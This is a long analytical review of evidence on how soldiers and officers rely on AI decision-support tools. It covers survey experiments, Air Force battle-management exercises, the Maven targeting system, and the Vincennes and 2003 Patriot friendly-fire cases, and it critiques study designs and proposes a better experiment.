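Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching, which includes instruction on AI for every cadet, may explain the cadets' lower error rate. But cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences between them and the civilians could also explain it. The Army selects its cadets, 72% of the cadets were men compared with 43% of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries.

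The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had knowingly used an AI tool. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its tail does not depend on knowing about technology. That is a fair defence of comparing the first answers, but a weaker one for the second answers, because three years of seeing chatbots make things up could change how anyone treats an algorithm's advice.

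One of the paper's results suggests that knowing about AI did not protect the cadets. They scored much higher than the civilians on the index of AI background, 0.41 compared with 0.25. But in the analysis of errors, people with a stronger background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for background. Practice scores did not predict errors either, though five images are a crude test of skill. The cadets may have tried harder than people filling in an online survey, or their military training may have taught them to commit to a decision.

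The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) is stronger than the study's design supports. An academy could cheaply test whether AI instruction has this effect by giving it to half of a year's intake before the test and the other half afterwards. Horowitz himself told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

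The cadets were 25 percentage points more accurate in practice than civilians of the same age, which also weakens the earlier survey as a guide to military behaviour. Horowitz and Kahn had defended testing the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform an identification task differently.

### Approving strikes in Israel

Approving an attack is a different kind of decision from identifying an aircraft. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested this decision with a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The University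 of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a planned survey experiment in which participants assess intelligence that either an AI or human analysts provide about a target.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was largest in scenarios with high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the recommendation. Shereshevsky adds that the research team found no evidence of automation bias, and he stresses that this is one study with clear limits. He does not give the size of the gap.

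The result is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Shereshevsky points out that scholars have often repeated this assumption with little evidence. But the study has two limits. Participants' answers could not get anyone killed, and participants knew that researchers would see those answers. One reader of Schneier's post raised the second limit in the comments, citing the disputed press reports of hasty approvals in Gaza.

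The other limit is that the effect of explanations may come from comparing two experiments that could have differed in other ways. This would be the case if another reader's summary there is right that both experiments compared AI with human analysts, but only the second showed the data behind each recommendation. The gap in approval between AI and human proposals could also close either because participants with more detail approved more of the AI's proposals or because they approved fewer of the humans'. An army that wants its officers to use the software would welcome the first result, while the second would suggest that officers had been trusting their colleagues too easily.

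### Bias or sound caution?

The lower approval of AI proposals, which the study's abstract calls "algorithmic aversion", shows aversion only if the AI's advice was at least as good as the analysts'. An officer who doesn't know how accurate the AI is has a good reason to hesitate.

Take an officer who values hitting a genuine target at 1 and counts the harm of hitting a wrong one as 7. Approving the strike makes sense only if the chance that the target is genuine is higher than:

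harm of a wrong strike ÷ (harm of a wrong strike + value of a right one) = 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5%

From long experience, the officer expects human intelligence to be right 90% of the time. The AI has no track record, and the officer thinks it might be right between 75% and 95% of the time, with a best guess of 85%. This officer should approve a strike based on human intelligence but refuse one based on the AI's. If a mistake would do only 2 units of harm, the threshold for approval drops to 67%, and the officer should approve the strike in either case.

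So an officer with no prejudice against machines would produce the pattern the Israeli study found, a gap that opens up as collateral damage grows. The effect of explanations is also consistent with this account, because officers who can see the evidence for a particular target can judge the case itself and rely less on the source's general reputation.

Real aversion to AI could produce the same results as caution about an unknown system. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give participants the same measured error rate for the AI and the human analysts. If officers still approved fewer of the AI's proposals than the analysts', that caution could not explain the difference.

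The finding of no automation bias also needs careful interpretation. Officers who approve fewer AI proposals than human ones are not deferring more to the AI than to their colleagues, but they might still defer too much to both. For example, if they approved 80% of unsound AI proposals and 90% of unsound human ones, they would appear averse to algorithms despite accepting most of the AI's mistakes. To detect this, researchers need to include proposals they know to be wrong.

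Shereshevsky also raises a problem that a lower approval rate would not solve. He and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University argue that software can find lawful targets so much faster than people that armies attack far more of them. He imagines a human process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers had approved all 100, they would have to reject more than 99% of the AI's proposals to keep the number of strikes the same. Aversion to AI advice could not plausibly produce that many rejections. He says this part of his essay is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies without such software would hold back.

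### Shoot or hold fire

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether AI labels help soldiers decide when to fire (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In 2024, they showed video clips to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared near the colleagues. The trainee could aim with the mouse and click to shoot, or let the clip run out.

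The stranger carried a gun in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and captions like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that recognises objects in video. Some of the captions were wrong. The trainees had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so each clip had a correct answer under the laws of war and their rules.

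The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves. They note that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume soldiers will pay attention to it.

In one set of clips, in which the stranger held a gun or a phone, the trainees seem to have done so well on their own that no label could help. In the other set, the published estimates imply that with clearer footage they chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. They did even worse with blurrier footage. An accurate caption reading "camera" could have prevented many of these mistakes, but there is no sign that it did.

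However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Given the margins of error, correct labels may have raised or lowered accuracy in those clearer clips by as much as eight or nine points compared with the average clip. The researchers also told the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, which may have weakened any effect.

Also, the labels only identified objects, but the order to fire depended on intent. According to the briefing, civilians in the area carried weapons too, so even a perfect object detector would have left the hardest part of the decision to the gunner. The result is therefore weak evidence about software that shows a gunner something they can't see, such as a heat signature behind a wall or the track of a vehicle over the past hour.

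### What officers say they would trust

Some of the evidence comes from surveys of attitudes, which are easier to run than simulations. Kahn and colleagues cite two studies of the American military, one by Lushenko and Sparrow on cadets' attitudes to future war and one by Lushenko that used a conjoint experiment. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge invented options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that people in some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

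Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey experiment that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology and measured how willing service members were to partner with it on the battlefield. Its author argues that earlier research on Australian and Korean soldiers was mostly descriptive and could not establish what causes soldiers to trust a machine. Varying the attributes at random addresses that problem, but the experiment still measures only what people say they would do with a system they have never used.

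The West Point data give a reason to doubt that people's stated trust in AI predicts their behaviour. The cadets' average score for trust in AI was almost the same as the civilians' (0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the cadets followed wrong advice half as often. In the combined sample, people who trusted AI more were not significantly more likely to follow its wrong advice. Patton and Wickens found a similarly weak link between trust and dependence in civilian research.

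Civilians and cadets differed more clearly on individual questions than on the overall score. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were the larger group by 7 points. But the cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's potential benefits and much less likely to call it sinister.

### Why the results seem to conflict

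Not every experiment found reluctance. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it had limited abilities and could be wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Right answer known? | Response to AI |
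|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | Changed answers | Yes, but not used in the main analysis | Followed it about as often as a human |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Changes to wrong answers | Yes, on the easier images | Cadets misled half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Willingness to approve a strike | Not part of the measure | Preferred human intelligence |
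| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Correct decision to fire or not | Yes | No clear effect |
| UC Merced | Members of the public | Changed minds after disagreement | The advice was random | Two-thirds gave way |

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from treating two different measures as one. An officer can be less willing to act on an AI's proposal than on a colleague's and still miss many of the AI's mistakes. The Israeli study measured the first tendency and the West Point study measured the second, so they neither contradict nor confirm each other. Researchers obscure the difference by using "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" for both tendencies.

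Participants' ability to check the advice for themselves probably explains some of the remaining differences. The Australian trainees watched the stranger for the length of the clip and could compare every label with the picture. In the aircraft task, people relied on advice more when the image hid the features they needed. The Israeli officers had the least information when the system gave a recommendation without its sources, yet they approved less often in that case, perhaps because they could refuse to strike. People in the aircraft task had to call each aircraft friendly or hostile, so those without a view of their own had little reason not to take the advice.

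Real operators only sometimes have that option. A targeting officer who doubts a proposal can often ask for more surveillance, while an air defence crew facing an incoming aircraft may have to choose within seconds. The Israeli result is more relevant to the officer, and the aircraft experiments are more relevant to the crew, although a survey question with a seven-second limit reproduces only the crew's deadline.

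### No fair comparison with the AI alone

None of these experiments compares a human-AI team with a realistic AI working alone. In the aircraft task, the researchers made the AI's advice right or wrong at random, which fixed its accuracy at about 50%. Cadets who could identify 77% of the practice images would easily beat it, so an army cannot use that comparison to judge a system that is right in 90% or 95% of cases. The Australian labels named objects but never recommended whether to fire. In the Israeli study, an AI acting alone would presumably have carried out every strike it proposed, and approval rates cannot show whether that would have been better or worse.

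The West Point counts allow a rough comparison of the team with the human alone. If half the AI's advice was right, the cadets corrected about 29 of their own mistakes by following it and introduced 20 new ones, a gain of about two percentage points that could easily be due to chance. The civilians corrected about 78 mistakes and introduced 143, a loss of about four points. Because the AI's advice was no better than a coin toss, people could benefit only by picking out the good advice, and the cadets at least avoided being harmed overall.

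Small changes to the same experiment would make it a better test. The researchers could give the AI a realistic error rate, concentrate its mistakes on a recognisable kind of image and tell participants how accurate it had been in trials. The experiment already includes images without advice, and every participant gives a first answer, so the researchers could score the human, the AI and the team on the same aircraft. They could then measure synergy in a military sample and see whether the cadets' reluctance to change their minds hurts their performance when the AI is usually right.

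## Do military staffs plan and target better with AI in exercises?

Military staffs in American exercises have planned faster with AI and considered more options, but the published results do not establish that they planned better. Most of the headline figures compare software with people, rather than crews using software with crews without it. The accounts also leave out how many people took part and how the judges scored their plans.

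### Matching weapons to targets

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas since 2025. In each one, developers spend about two weeks building software for a small part of battle management and testing it with military crews. Most crew members are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre.

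In the first event, American and Canadian personnel worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to the Air Force's initial analysis, with AI the staff made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions (Breaking Defense, *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*).

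These figures compare the crews' performance with and without AI. However, the crews had already practised on one scenario before they got the AI tools, so practice may account for some of the gain. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with AI.

DASH 2, in July 2025, covered choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and a military software team built the AI tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the final demonstrations compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

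That is the right comparison for measuring augmentation, but most of the published speeds are for the software, and they differ between accounts. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports figures from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the event. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports figures from Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, and Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a participant.

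| Source of the figures | Speed | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| General Claude | 8 seconds for the software, 16 minutes for operators | 10 with the software, 3 without |
| Department of War | Under 10 seconds for the software | 30 times as many |
| Colonel Ohlund | 16 times as fast | 30 times as many |
| Senior Airman Carranza | About 10 minutes without AI, much faster with it | – |

Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold increase in speed, not 16-fold, and ten options are only about three times as many as three. The officials may have been describing different tools or measures, but none of these accounts explains the method.

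The eight seconds also cover only the time the software took to list its options. A crew that spent 90 seconds checking each of ten options would need another 15 minutes, which would use up nearly all the time saved. A crew that checked only the top three would finish in under five minutes, but would find a good option only if the software had ranked one that high. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem, which is more than any crew could read.

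Officially, the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". About 70% of the recommendations from one company's software were valid, and the Air Force estimated that changing one algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The Air Force made that estimate after the fault was found, and only tests on new problems could show whether the corrected software would do that well.

General Claude gave The War Zone an example of an unworkable option. The software could assign a target to a weapon that has an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can prevent the sensor from detecting the target. He concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the options.

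Battle managers and software can make mistakes equally often but make different kinds. If software ignores cloud, all its infrared options for a cloudy area may fail for the same reason. An experienced battle manager could quickly rule them out, and the software might suggest something the manager had overlooked. Partners whose mistakes differ could do better together than either would alone, but the Air Force has not said how often crews caught the bad options.

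Some participants found the software's suggestions useful. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The operators who gain most from unfamiliar options may therefore also be the least able to judge whether those options would work.

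### Machine plans against human plans

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action, such as an airstrike with its supporting aircraft or the protection of a disabled warship. American, British and Canadian personnel took part. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, people typically needed about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

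This exercise compared AI with humans. DVIDS describes operators trying the tools alongside the developers, but gives no score for the plans the operators made with the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Scoring the revised plans would have shown whether the crews' changes made them better or worse.

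The gap of 49 percentage points is also a poor measure of how far AI alone outperforms a trained staff, because the 97% is the best score among several tools, while the 48% describes human performance in general. Picking the best result afterward exaggerates quality even when the tools are identical. If seven tools each had an 85% chance of producing a viable plan and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93%.

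Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the winning company's developers had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form their software could use. The comparison of one minute with 19 excludes the time this took. In a war, somebody would have to redo some of that work whenever the data changed.

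The people were working outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved other kinds of forces, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. They had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and solve the problems within an hour. The software had no military education, and according to Ohlund both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Unlike the software, people under pressure forgot or misremembered what they had read.

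The organisers wanted a stressful test, and the 48% figure comes from people facing unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar equipment. A staff planning the kind of mission it trains for every month would probably do better, and the advantage of AI would then be smaller.

The DASH 3 simulation did not fully model weather, which had exposed a weakness in DASH 2. Organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so DASH 3 was a weak test of whether developers had solved the problem General Claude described. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan without hallucinations can still overlook an important fact.

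Producing courses of action is also just one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for developing an executable plan. If producing them took 19 minutes of a three-hour planning process, cutting that to one minute would shorten the whole process by 10%. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational staffs and that he did not see them as replacements for human planners.

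A crew could still improve on software that produces viable plans 97% of the time, because rejecting a viable plan does little harm when there are others to choose from. If the crew rejects a tenth of the viable plans and two-thirds of the unworkable ones, the viable share of the remaining plans rises from 97% to nearly 99%. In a yes/no identification task, rejecting that much correct advice would add more errors than it removed. DASH 3 did not measure whether operators who struggled to write viable plans could recognise the unworkable ones.

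### Several tools in a row

In May 2026, the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One tool recommended possible actions against a target, another ranked the forces and weapons that could carry them out, and a third added any support they would need (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Different companies supplied the tools for each simulation, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

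Errors can build up in such a sequence. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time and no later tool corrects an earlier one, the final plan will be right only 73% of the time. A crew that checks the result after each step may catch more mistakes but will lose some of the time the software saves. Testing the three tools separately would not show how well the crew performs with all three in sequence.

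The main figure from MASH is one officer's recollection. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia said his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking without the AI tools, and a week later completed five or six in the same time with them. A gain that large probably does not come from practice alone. But the team had an extra week's experience, and it is unclear from the account whether the taskings were equally hard or how many contained mistakes. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

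Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of plans in the second week. Developers were changing the software during that time in response to the crews' comments. Better software and more experienced users could both have contributed to the increase. The crews both used the tools and evaluated them as experts, so their judgement of the results was not independent.

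The Air Force held another DASH event in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led a mixed crew through scenarios that included changes to the rules of engagement. In the article, an official from the research laboratory describes runs with and without the companies' tools, and says software assessed the runs as they took place. Comparing the two kinds of runs could show how much the tools speed up a crew's work, but the article gives no times or scores.

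It gives no workload figures either, although human performance specialists analysed the event. Frost said a well-designed human-machine team "can effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". ExecutiveGov reports that workload data supported a different finding, that Air Force and Space Force battle managers face the same kinds of challenge.

Lower workload would be useful if crews spent the spare attention on checking plans or watching for surprises. They might not, since operators with AI in the chemical plant experiment followed the state of the plant less closely. Finding out would require the Air Force to publish measures of what the crews noticed as well as how busy they felt.

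### Twenty soldiers and a cell of two thousand

The US Army's best-known result comes from the 18th Airborne Corps's work with the Maven Smart System, which American forces have since used in the 2026 war with Iran. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the source of the comparison mentioned earlier, in which about 20 people matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

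The Corps achieved this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying them, ruling out unlawful ones, assigning the rest to firing units and shooting. They began with simulations and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched a development exercise in June 2023.

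Probasco set out to explain how the Army developed the system, not to test it. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, and the report does not define the "performance" that the two cells had in common or give target counts, times or error rates. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* makes the stronger claim that the 20 soldiers managed "the same workload", but its source is the same report.

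The comparison also favours the smaller cell because it worked in an exercise, while the 2003 staff faced a real enemy. The smaller cell could also draw on two decades of improvements in satellites and computer networks. A fair test would give a present-day staff the same exercise with and without the software.

Much of the saving may come from bringing data together rather than from AI advice. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, as recalling that staff used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, software that only collected the data would let 60 people do the analysis that once took 2,000. Cukor was speaking loosely about the work in general, so this is not an estimate for the 2003 cell, but it suggests that staff numbers could fall a lot even if the AI never improves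 anyone's judgement.

Accuracy is the most important missing measure. A staff of 20 that matched the older cell's output but struck more wrong targets would not have matched its performance. According to press accounts of tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the Corps' own analysts. Those figures are now old, and they compare the AI with humans rather than measuring the two together. If they were typical of the system at the time, the analysts were the stronger partner. Civilian human-AI teams have most often outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was stronger. Without a score for analysts using Maven, nobody outside the Army can tell whether these teams also did better than either alone.

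Probasco reports some sensible reliance on AI. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with developers to improve it. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. These accounts come from interviews, so they include only failures that somebody noticed. The War Zone mentions a test in which a pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him. Unlike the soldiers, who were responding to how the system had performed, he rejected the assistant before it had a record in that flight.

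Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If one commander had to approve every decision, he or she would have 3.6 seconds for each. The civilian experiments on time pressure suggest that people working this fast would accept more of the software's mistakes, at least when they saw its advice at the same time as the case.

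The comparison of 20 with 2,000 has become a benchmark for other plans. In 2026, CSET suggested that similar software could bring comparable improvements to ammunition supply and to the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions. Its case studies describe what might be possible and did not involve trials. CSET identified access to data as the main obstacle, because units keep much of it in slides and their own spreadsheets. This fits the view that a large part of Maven's benefit came from organising information.

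### Language models and staff wargames

Studies of language models for military planning mostly test the software without a staff. Goecks and Waytowich developed *COA-GPT* in 2024 to draft courses of action. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) reports that it makes planning much faster and follows the commander's intent more closely. The same paper describes a proposal for people and AI to refine the drafts together, which would test them as a team.

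*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes research in which language models respond to simulated military crises. Because the model takes the commander's role, such wargames can show how it reasons or when it escalates, but not how a human commander would use its advice. According to the paper, AI support that follows military doctrine through the entire planning cycle "remains largely unexplored".

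The Navy joined Scarlet Dragon, NATO members took part in one Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and four allied nations observed MASH. Accounts of these events do not give separate results for these groups, so they add little evidence about whether the gains carry over to other services or allied forces.

The armed forces are already moving to software that acts with less human direction. In June 2026, the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that these practices do not support broad claims about how such systems will behave in use.

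An agent with a memory can change from week to week even if nobody updates it, and agents that work well separately may conflict when combined. Richard and colleagues did not assess how well operators can supervise the agents, because that requires experiments with people.

### A design that could show a team gain

A convincing experiment would give the same problems to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. It would also need a group of people with well-organised data but no AI advice, because data preparation may explain much of the DASH 3 and Maven results.

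| Group | What comparing it with the other groups would reveal |
|---|---|
| Crew with its usual systems | How well staffs plan now |
| Crew with cleaned data in one display | What better access to data adds |
| Crew with the same data and AI advice | What the advice adds |
| AI alone, using its top-ranked plan | What the crew's judgement adds |

After giving the crews equal practice, the organisers would assign them at random to the first three groups. They would use the same software version throughout and clear its memory before each session. They would measure the time from the arrival of the problem to a plan that the commander could order, and record data preparation separately.

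Experienced planners would then score every plan without knowing who or what had produced it. Someone would first have to rewrite the plans in a common format, because their style could reveal the source. The judges would need to agree on a scoring rule in advance, with separate marks for whether a plan would work, how well it met the commander's intent and how much harm it risked to civilians. Having two judges score each plan would show how much the results depend on opinion.

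The experiment could be fairly small. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 200 plans per group to distinguish a group whose plans are viable 80% of the time from one that reaches 90%. At DASH 2's rate of about 20 problems an hour, each group would need about ten one-hour sessions. It would need more if plans by the same crew tended to succeed or fail together, so ten crews working for an hour each would provide better evidence than one crew working for ten hours.

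The organisers would also plant errors in some of the AI's plans, such as an infrared weapon assigned to a target under cloud or an aircraft without enough fuel to return. They would count how many planted errors the crews caught and how many sound plans the crews rejected. They would have to exclude the planted cases from the comparison with AI alone, since these would make the software look worse than it is.

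It is harder to test whether crews catch rare errors. If one in ten of the 200 AI-assisted problems contained a planted error, crews would have only 20 chances to catch one, and a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Planting errors in half the problems would reduce the margin to about ten points, but crews who found mistakes that often would check far more carefully than they would with a reliable system. Spreading the planted errors over months of routine training would keep them rare while producing enough cases to measure the catch rate.

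## What happened when forces used automated advice in combat?

In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread correct data from its combat system and shot down an airliner. In 2003 American missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft after the batteries' systems wrongly reported incoming missiles. Official investigations established much of what happened in both cases. The evidence on Israeli software in Gaza and American software in Iran is weaker, because most of it comes from press reports and officials' statements.

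### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, displayed the tracks and guided missiles. Investigators recovered its data tapes, so the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the consoles had shown with what the crew reported.

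| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type | None, since Aegis could not identify types | F-14 fighter |
| Identification code | Mode III, code 6760, as the airport had assigned | Mode II, code 1100, which intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending just before the ship fired |
| Position | Inside the civilian air corridor, 3 or 4 miles off its centre | Off its route and moving to attack |

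Some accounts go further and claim that Aegis recognised the airliner. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the system "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft". Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in the West Point paper and use the case to show the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

The Vincennes shootdown is poor evidence of algorithm aversion because, according to the official report, Aegis made no identification for the crew to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, which remained a matter for human judgement, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. Airliners use Mode III transponder signals, but an attacker could use them as a disguise. The aircraft's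 steady climb fitted an airliner better than an attacker, but the crew had to draw that conclusion themselves.

The F-14 label probably began with a signal from another aircraft. An operator pointed the ship's identification equipment at the airport and received a single Mode II reply. The equipment does not follow a moving aircraft unless the operator adjusts it by hand, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried to the ship by unusual atmospheric conditions. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into Aegis. Only one officer in the control room questioned the label, suggesting that the aircraft might be commercial.

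The altitude mistake is harder to explain because the correct figures were on the consoles. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the sailor who reported a descent would have had a steadily rising altitude on his own display. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same information in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. Captain Rogers had set his large display to follow the gunboats, and it could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him.

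Crist thought the most reasonable explanation was stress combined with "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening may reject information that does not fit, or misperceive it to make it fit. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier, intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and the aircraft was flying towards the ship without answering warnings. Someone convinced that an F-14 was attacking might well expect it to dive. But this explanation is an inference. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

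Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because Rogers had very little time and would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft from that airport as potentially hostile. The timing gives Crist's view some support. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back when the aircraft got there, partly because it was emitting no radar signals. He decided to fire about two minutes later, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. But the aircraft was also nearing the range at which he believed he could wait no longer.

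The findings about the flight are more reliable than the judgement that the crew acted reasonably, because the findings rest on recorded data, while the judgement came from the crew's own superiors. The data also showed that Crowe's first public account was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor.

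Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system with two main modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is easier to confuse a missile with a friendly aircraft.

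During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that the batteries were poorly connected to other air defence systems. It also found that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions of this war.

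In the first 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system misclassified even one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, about four of its 13 missile reports, or nearly a third, would be false.

Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 sorties, but Hawley points out that two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. An operator deciding whether to trust a report of a missile needs the rate per engagement, because most sorties never produced such a report.

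The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed their battery was under attack. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. The Defense Science Board considered the problem much wider because the identification equipment had also performed badly in many training exercises. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and the speed of the response were probably enough to cause the loss, although other systems might have prevented it.

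The sources conflict over whether a person approved the shot at the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues, comparing Patriot and Aegis, write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. They presumably mean the Tornado, since the batteries were in automatic mode when they destroyed the F/A-18. But Hawley's account suggests that the batteries were already using automatic mode before the F/A-18 incident. Either an operator accepted wrong advice by confirming the shot, or the crew failed to stop the system in the short time available.

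After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced the track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

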